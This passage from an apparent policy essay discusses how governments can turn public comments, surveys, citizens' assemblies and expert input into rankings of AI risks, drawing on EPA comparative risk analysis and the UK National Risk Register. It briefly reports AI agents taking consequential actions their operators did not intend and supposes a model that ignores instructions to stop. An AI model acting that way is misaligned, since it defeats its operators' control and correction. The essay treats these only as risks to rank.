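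Opinions about AI change over time. Semafor reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals are now concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives' concern has hardly changed. Some of these answers may reflect people's opinions of the politicians who talk about AI. Officials could repeat their main questions every year, and give half of the respondents a short, balanced briefing first to see how much it changes their answers.

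### Who controls the method?

Organizers can steer an assembly by choosing its experts, reading material and questions, and they can also steer a public vote on its recommendations. In Canada, young people met in four forums between November 2025 and April 2026 to write recommendations for the national AI strategy. The organizers then put the recommendations online for anyone to vote on. *Report on the Online Participation complementing the GEN(Z)AI National Youth Forums* describes the results as validating the recommendations.

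The votes only weakly support that, because the organizers found voters through a social media campaign and the wording favored agreement. One item stated that widespread chatbot use risks a loss of critical thinking, then asked whether acting on this was a priority. Of the 351 people who answered, 94% called it a high or top priority. In a separate question, 84% said the same about emotional dependence on chatbots, but voters didn't have to choose between the two.

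In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments, so that parties with a stake in the outcome do not organize it. A cheaper safeguard is to let opponents choose some of the experts and to publish everything the members read. Assemblies also sometimes reach conclusions their organizers may not like. The British jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in medicine, while the regulator was preparing guidance on explanations.

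A government can also pick the method that supports the policy it wants. If it wanted strict rules, it could quote the 73% who are concerned about human survival, and if it didn't, it could quote the 6% who rank AI among their top issues. Both figures are accurate. Roser's comparison shows that switching between those five surveys couldn't have made Americans look enthusiastic about AI, but it could have made the optimists look much more numerous.

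Officials can limit this by announcing before a consultation opens which methods they will use, publishing the exact questions and promising to release all the results. They could also include one of the survey questions on the consultation's comment form. If 83% of commenters and 30% of survey respondents said they were worried about AI, readers would see how unusual the commenters were.

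## How can testimony be turned into a ranking of risks?

After officials have read the comments, surveyed the public and consulted experts, they still have to decide which AI risks come first. Environmental agencies, which have faced a similar problem since the 1980s, developed comparative risk analysis to help governments compare environmental problems and decide where to direct their efforts. Konisky reviews this tool in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*. In *Ranking Risks*, Fischhoff (1995) proposed a general procedure for ranking risks and discussed what to do with the finished list.

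For AI, the work could have eight steps, and different testimony helps with each.

| Step | Testimony that helps most |
|---|---|
| List the risks that commenters raise | Personal accounts, including paragraphs people add to campaign letters |
| Add risks that no commenter could have witnessed | Expert papers, safety tests and reports of near misses |
| Separate evidence from preferences | Every kind, since most comments contain both |
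| Judge likelihood and severity, with a range | Expert estimates with reasons; companies' data on how people use their products |
| Choose how much weight each kind of harm gets | Campaign letters as a sign of concern, checked against surveys and citizens' assemblies |
| Rank the risks | None |
| Test whether the ranking is stable | Criticism from people who dispute the scores or weights |
| Publish the ranking and the reasons | Replies from commenters who think officials misread the evidence |

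### Making the list

In the invented docket of 10,000 comments, people raised three AI risks: chatbots that harm children, lost jobs and cyberattacks. The 450 company briefs about compliance costs don't describe an AI risk, but officials will need them later to compare possible responses. A risk belongs on the list of risks even if only one person reported it.

Nobody in the docket mentioned losing control of AI, so officials have to add that risk themselves. Near misses can help them describe it. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the UK Parliament that over the summer several AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute reported these incidents, which few members of the public could have seen. The incidents are only partial evidence about a loss of control, because an agent that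 exceeds its instructions during one task is much less dangerous than one nobody can stop.

The EPA learned that a ranking of risks depends heavily on which problems are listed and how they are defined. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 EPA managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems, which they had defined to match the agency's laws and programs. A committee of 39 scientists and other experts reviewed their work in *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by the EPA's Science Advisory Board. The committee objected that the list mixed pollutants with sources of pollution, such as oil spills, and with the people exposed, such as workers. The list also left out habitat loss and declining genetic diversity, which the committee considered very serious.

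A government that asked each ministry for its AI risks could easily repeat these mistakes. It might list "deepfakes", "threats to elections" and "loss of trust" separately, although one fake video could involve all three. A risk that no ministry handled would be missing from the list. Officials can reduce such omissions by publishing the list before scoring it and inviting people to propose additions.

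### Scoring likelihood and severity

Officials have to set aside the preferences in the comments before they score the risks, then use those preferences later to choose the weights. They do this because the number of people who care about something is a poor guide to how much damage its loss would do. The EPA Science Advisory Board pointed out that few people would pay to protect plankton and fungi, although economically valuable ecosystems depend on them.

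A government can score very different risks on the same scale, as the UK does in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register covers 95 risks, and officials give each one two scores, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
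| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

For each risk, officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local organizations then challenge the assessments. A future pandemic, for example, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

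The broad bands suit weak evidence, but they can mislead readers who compare risks. Two risks can both score 4 even if one is almost five times as likely as the other. Officials also assess malicious acts over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats change faster. A cyberattack with a 3% chance of happening within two years scores 3. At the same rate, it would have about a 7% chance of happening within five years, and an accident with that five-year chance scores 4. The different time periods would complicate comparisons of AI risks, since the same power cut could result from a criminal's AI-written malware or an AI agent's mistake.

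Severity scores also contain value judgments. In their panel study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues counted both a million deaths and worldwide authoritarian rule as catastrophic, though they acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Their scale left a gap between "severe" financial losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fitted neither category.

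Officials will have too little data to score some risks with confidence. The EPA Science Advisory Board recommended considering how many people are exposed, how likely the harm is, and how severe, lasting and widespread it would be. The board thought some lasting and widespread problems should rank high even when the data are incomplete, and compared acting on them to paying an insurance premium.

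This is a good reason not to rank loss of control last merely because it has no victims yet. But insurers set premiums using records of past fires and accidents, and no such records exist for losing control of AI. The comparison with insurance therefore doesn't show how much a government should spend on preventing it.

### Where does AI rank in Britain?

AI has no score in the UK register because the government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually does damage. The government scores only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. It does consider how AI affects acute risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

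The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term problems, including climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials chose them after consulting experts inside and outside government. They decided not to score the problems by probability and impact because they considered this less effective for systemic, lasting ones. The AI entry describes biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, crime and other harms, without ranking them or mentioning loss of control. A diagram on the same pages links AI to the design of biological weapons.

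In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) replied for the government that the science ministry's separate AI Risk Register included them, but did not say how that register ranked them. The national register published in July still classed AI as a chronic risk.

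The government's reasoning works for lost jobs, which may build up over years, but not for every AI risk. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced preparations for serious incidents involving AI agents, and warned that one could spread faster and wider than other major emergencies. Such an incident fits the government's definition of an acute risk. Officials could score a sudden AI incident on the national risk grid and keep treating job losses separately.

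### Choosing the weights

Suppose officials give each of three AI risks two scores from 0 to 100, one for the harm it causes now and one for the worst outcome they consider plausible. The example leaves out lost jobs to keep it short.

| Risk (invented scores) | Present harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harm to children | 80 | 30 |
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 60 |
| Loss of human control over AI | 10 | 100 |

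To combine the two scores, officials give present harm a weight, w, between 0 and 1. The worst case gets the remaining weight, 1 − w, so each risk's total is:

w × present harm + (1 − w) × worst case

The total for harm to children is 80w + 30(1 − w), or 30 + 50w. The total for cyberattacks is 60, whatever the weight w. The total for loss of control is 10w + 100(1 − w), or 100 − 90w.

| Weight on present harm (w) | Children | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
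|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 60 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 | 37 |

Harm to children ranks first when 30 + 50w is more than 60, which means w is above 0.6. Loss of control ranks first when 100 − 90w is more than 60, which means w is below about 0.44. Cyberattacks rank first between those values.

The docket can't supply w, because w expresses how much a society minds harm today compared with a possible disaster. Better evidence about chatbots can change the 80 but not w. The EPA Science Advisory Board faced similar questions, such as whether a risk to infants is more serious than a risk to old people. It concluded that values will always influence such rankings, and that they should.

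A government can use surveys and citizens' assemblies to learn what weight the public might choose, but somebody has to make the decision and answer for it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of the ten gaps it identifies in British AI policy is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Parliament could challenge the choice of w directly if a minister made it in public, but would see only the finished ranking if officials made it without saying so.

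A minister also needs to know what the scores mean before choosing a weight. If officials redefined the top of the worst-case scale as a disaster twice as bad, all the worst-case scores would halve. At w = 0.5, risks to children would then lead with 47.5, followed by cyberattacks with 45 and loss of control with 30, even though neither the risks nor the weight had changed. Officials should therefore describe what a score of 100 means on each scale and ask people which of the two outcomes they would rather prevent, not just how much they care about "present harm".

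Officials may also wrongly let the same letters affect the ranking twice. Suppose the evidence supports a score of only 60 for the present harm to children, but officials respond to 8,000 campaign letters by raising it to 80 and choosing a higher w. With a score of 60, the total for children would be 30 + 30w, which never exceeds 60, so children's safety could never rank ahead of cyberattacks. Copies of one letter add almost no evidence of harm, so their number should affect only the choice of w.

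### Can groups agree on a ranking?

People can also rank risks without a formula, by reading about each one and putting them in order. Florig, Morgan and colleagues developed a method for this in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (2001). They had noticed that most earlier rankings described risks inconsistently, and that nobody had checked whether other people would reach the same results.

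In the method used by Florig and colleagues, experts define the risks, decide which attributes matter, such as the number of deaths or how uncertain the estimates are, and describe each risk on a standard summary sheet. Members of the public or other groups then use the sheets to rank the risks in structured exercises. Florig and colleagues tested the method on a fictional middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

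In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked the school's risks both individually and in groups. They used a holistic procedure, in which people judge each risk as a whole, and a multiattribute procedure, which calculates a ranking from the importance people give to each attribute. The two procedures produced reasonably consistent rankings. Individuals and groups also ranked the risks similarly, even though they did not always agree on how important the attributes were.

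In the AI example, cyberattacks rank first or second at every value of w. They would rank third only if both of the other totals were above 60, which no value of w allows. Two ministers who disagree about w could therefore still agree to put cyberattacks in the top two.

The experiment is encouraging, but risk managers do this kind of work for a living, and dangers at a school are much more familiar than loss of control over AI. The participants were very satisfied with their groups' decisions, which may make people more willing to accept a ranking but doesn't make it correct. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports a later test of the method with five small groups in China.

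For an AI ranking, a summary sheet on chatbots and children could state how many children use chatbots, what harms families have reported, what tests have found and how much experts disagree. It could quote a parent's account beside the figures. The people who write the sheets would have a lot of influence, so officials should let critics of each sheet add a short objection before the groups read it.

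### Would the ranking survive small changes?

The totals in the AI example look more exact than they are. If cyberattacks scored 65 on both scales, they would lead for any w between about 0.39 and 0.7. If they scored 55, they would never lead outright, and all three risks would tie at w = 0.5. Few officials could justify a score of 60 rather than 55, so they should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest scores they consider reasonable.

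Saeri and colleagues found much smaller differences. The average severity of the top five AI risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on their five-point scale. Numbering these risks from one to five would make a difference of 0.05 points look important. Experts also disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, and an average hides that disagreement.

Officials can reduce this problem by sorting risks into a few groups, such as high, medium and low. When the US Department of Homeland Security adapted the deliberative method for threats at the border, it similarly sought agreement on which threats stood out from the rest, according to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*. A risk near the line between "high" and "medium" can still switch groups after a small change in its score.

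New evidence should change the scores without changing w. Suppose that, after incidents like those Narayan reported, officials raised the present harm score for loss of control from 10 to 30. Its total would become 100 − 70w, so it would rank first for any w below about 0.57, instead of 0.44. A government that had chosen w = 0.5 would have to move loss of control from a tie for second place to first. If the government quietly raised w to keep cyberattacks first, readers could see this only if it had published both the old and new values of w.

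### Overlapping and missing risks

Saeri and colleagues list "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" as separate risks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" includes harm that could also happen by accident or because an AI system pursues the wrong goals. They accept that the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either. A government that added the two scores to decide how much to spend on AI security would count some of the same disasters twice.

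Splitting a risk can push it down the ranking. If officials divided cyberattacks into attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids, and gave each a score of 20 on both scales, none of them could come first, because harm to children always totals at least 30. An official could use this to lower the rank of cyberattacks without changing any evidence. One way to test a ranking is to merge and split the categories in a few reasonable ways and see whether the same risks stay near the top.

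The way officials define harm can also exclude a risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about harm to AI systems, but none of their ten areas of harm included AI systems as possible victims. Experts struggled with the question, and the researchers caution against treating the resulting low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. In a public consultation, officials could keep a separate list of concerns that their scales can't measure, so that a low score doesn't make those concerns look trivial.

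### The largest risk may not come first

The EPA Science Advisory Board recommended that the agency look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. These depend on what the available remedies cost and how well they work, so even a perfect ranking of risks by size would not be enough to decide where to spend money.

At w = 0.5, cyberattacks lead with 60 points and harm to children has 55. Suppose $100 million spent on network security would reduce the total for cyberattacks by 5 points, while $20 million spent on testing chatbots would reduce the total for harm to children by 10. The chatbot program would remove half a point per million dollars, ten times as much as the security program, so it should come first in the budget even though it addresses a smaller risk.

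The 450 company briefs are useful here because companies know more than officials about what testing would cost them. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the cost, so officials could ask for the calculations behind an estimate and compare it with what companies have spent on similar tests in other countries.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts how much it would cost to reduce each risk or which remedies would work. The experts did expect cost-effective safeguards to reduce every risk, and some of the largest expected falls were among the risks that started highest. Those risks may be easier to reduce, or they may only have had further to fall. The researchers also note that a catastrophic risk with no effective remedy may call for a different response, such as restricting the use of the most advanced systems. If officials divided each risk's score by the cost of reducing it,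 they might drop such a risk from the list.

Arguments about cost can also dominate a ranking. Advocates of requiring cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections used the EPA's 1987 report to argue their case, although EPA staff had set out to compare risks. A government can guard against this by publishing its ranking of risks by size before it adds the costs, so that readers can see which risks moved and why.

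Some actions reduce several risks at once. Testing an AI model before release might reveal that it gives dangerous advice to children, helps write malware and ignores instructions to stop. A government that funded work on only the top risk on its list could overlook the value of such tests, so it should compare actions as well as risks.

### The case for several rankings

In 1987, the EPA staff compared the 31 problems separately for cancer, other health risks, damage to nature and effects on welfare, such as damage to buildings. They did not try to produce a single list. They also compared their judgments with public opinion. *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia article, quotes their conclusion that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks".

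The staff considered indoor air pollution and global warming relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites a relatively low one. But polls cited by the agency showed high public concern about chemical waste and low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming, according to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter.

If the EPA had averaged the two rankings, hazardous waste and global warming might both have ranked in the middle, and readers wouldn't have known that the staff and the public disagreed about them. Officials could use two separate lists to decide which questions to investigate. The staff's concern about global warming looks justified today. The comparison is less clear for hazardous waste, because the staff ranked the risk that remained after existing controls. A low rank could mean that cleanup programs were working, which wouldn't justify cutting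 them.

The agency later asked its Science Advisory Board to merge some of the categories as far as possible. The board's health subcommittee doubted that any ranking of health risks could be accurate at the time, because there was too little information about people's exposure to pollutants and the long-term effects.

For AI, a government could publish separate rankings by present harm, worst case and public concern. In the invented example, harm to children ranks first for present harm, followed by cyberattacks and loss of control, and the order is reversed for the worst case. Publishing both lists shows that the argument is about values and that cyberattacks rank fairly high on each, which a single total of 60 would hide.

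With three separate lists, a finance minister still has only one budget, and officials could justify almost any decision by citing whichever list suited them. Solving these problems doesn't require a single ranking of every risk. Officials need the weight w only when two risks compete for the same money, staff or time in the legislature. A consumer regulator can investigate chatbots while a security institute tests whether AI agents stay under control, and neither has to decide whose risk is worse. When risks do compete, officials can choose between them and publish the weight they used.

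Separate lists have a drawback, though, if officials never compare them. As long as AI has no score on Britain's grid, a reader can't tell whether the government considers a serious incident involving AI agents more or less urgent than a flood. Scoring that one incident on the grid would allow the comparison without forcing every AI risk into the same format.

### Publishing the reasons

A published ranking should include enough detail for a critic to reproduce it. For each risk, officials could give the scores and their ranges, the evidence behind them and the strongest objection they received. They could then state the weight, w, and explain why they chose it. In the invented example, the entry for cyberattacks might read: "Cyberattacks rank first at w = 0.5, but second if w is above 0.6 or below 0.44. This assumes scores of 60. If those scores fell to 55, there would be a three-way tie."

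A parent who thinks children should come first would then know what to challenge. She could argue that the present harm should score higher than 80 and send a chat log as evidence. Or she could accept the scores and argue that the government should give more weight to harm that is already happening, which would require no evidence about chatbots.

The government should also state which risks its agencies have the power to act on. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA devoted far more resources to hazardous waste sites than to indoor air pollution and pesticides, which its own staff considered greater risks. This was partly because about a dozen laws, often with different aims and standards, left the agency little freedom to set priorities by risk. An AI regulator could face the same obstacle if its legislature has given it powers over chatbots but none over the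 testing of advanced models. If the government published that limit beside the ranking, legislators could see which powers are missing.
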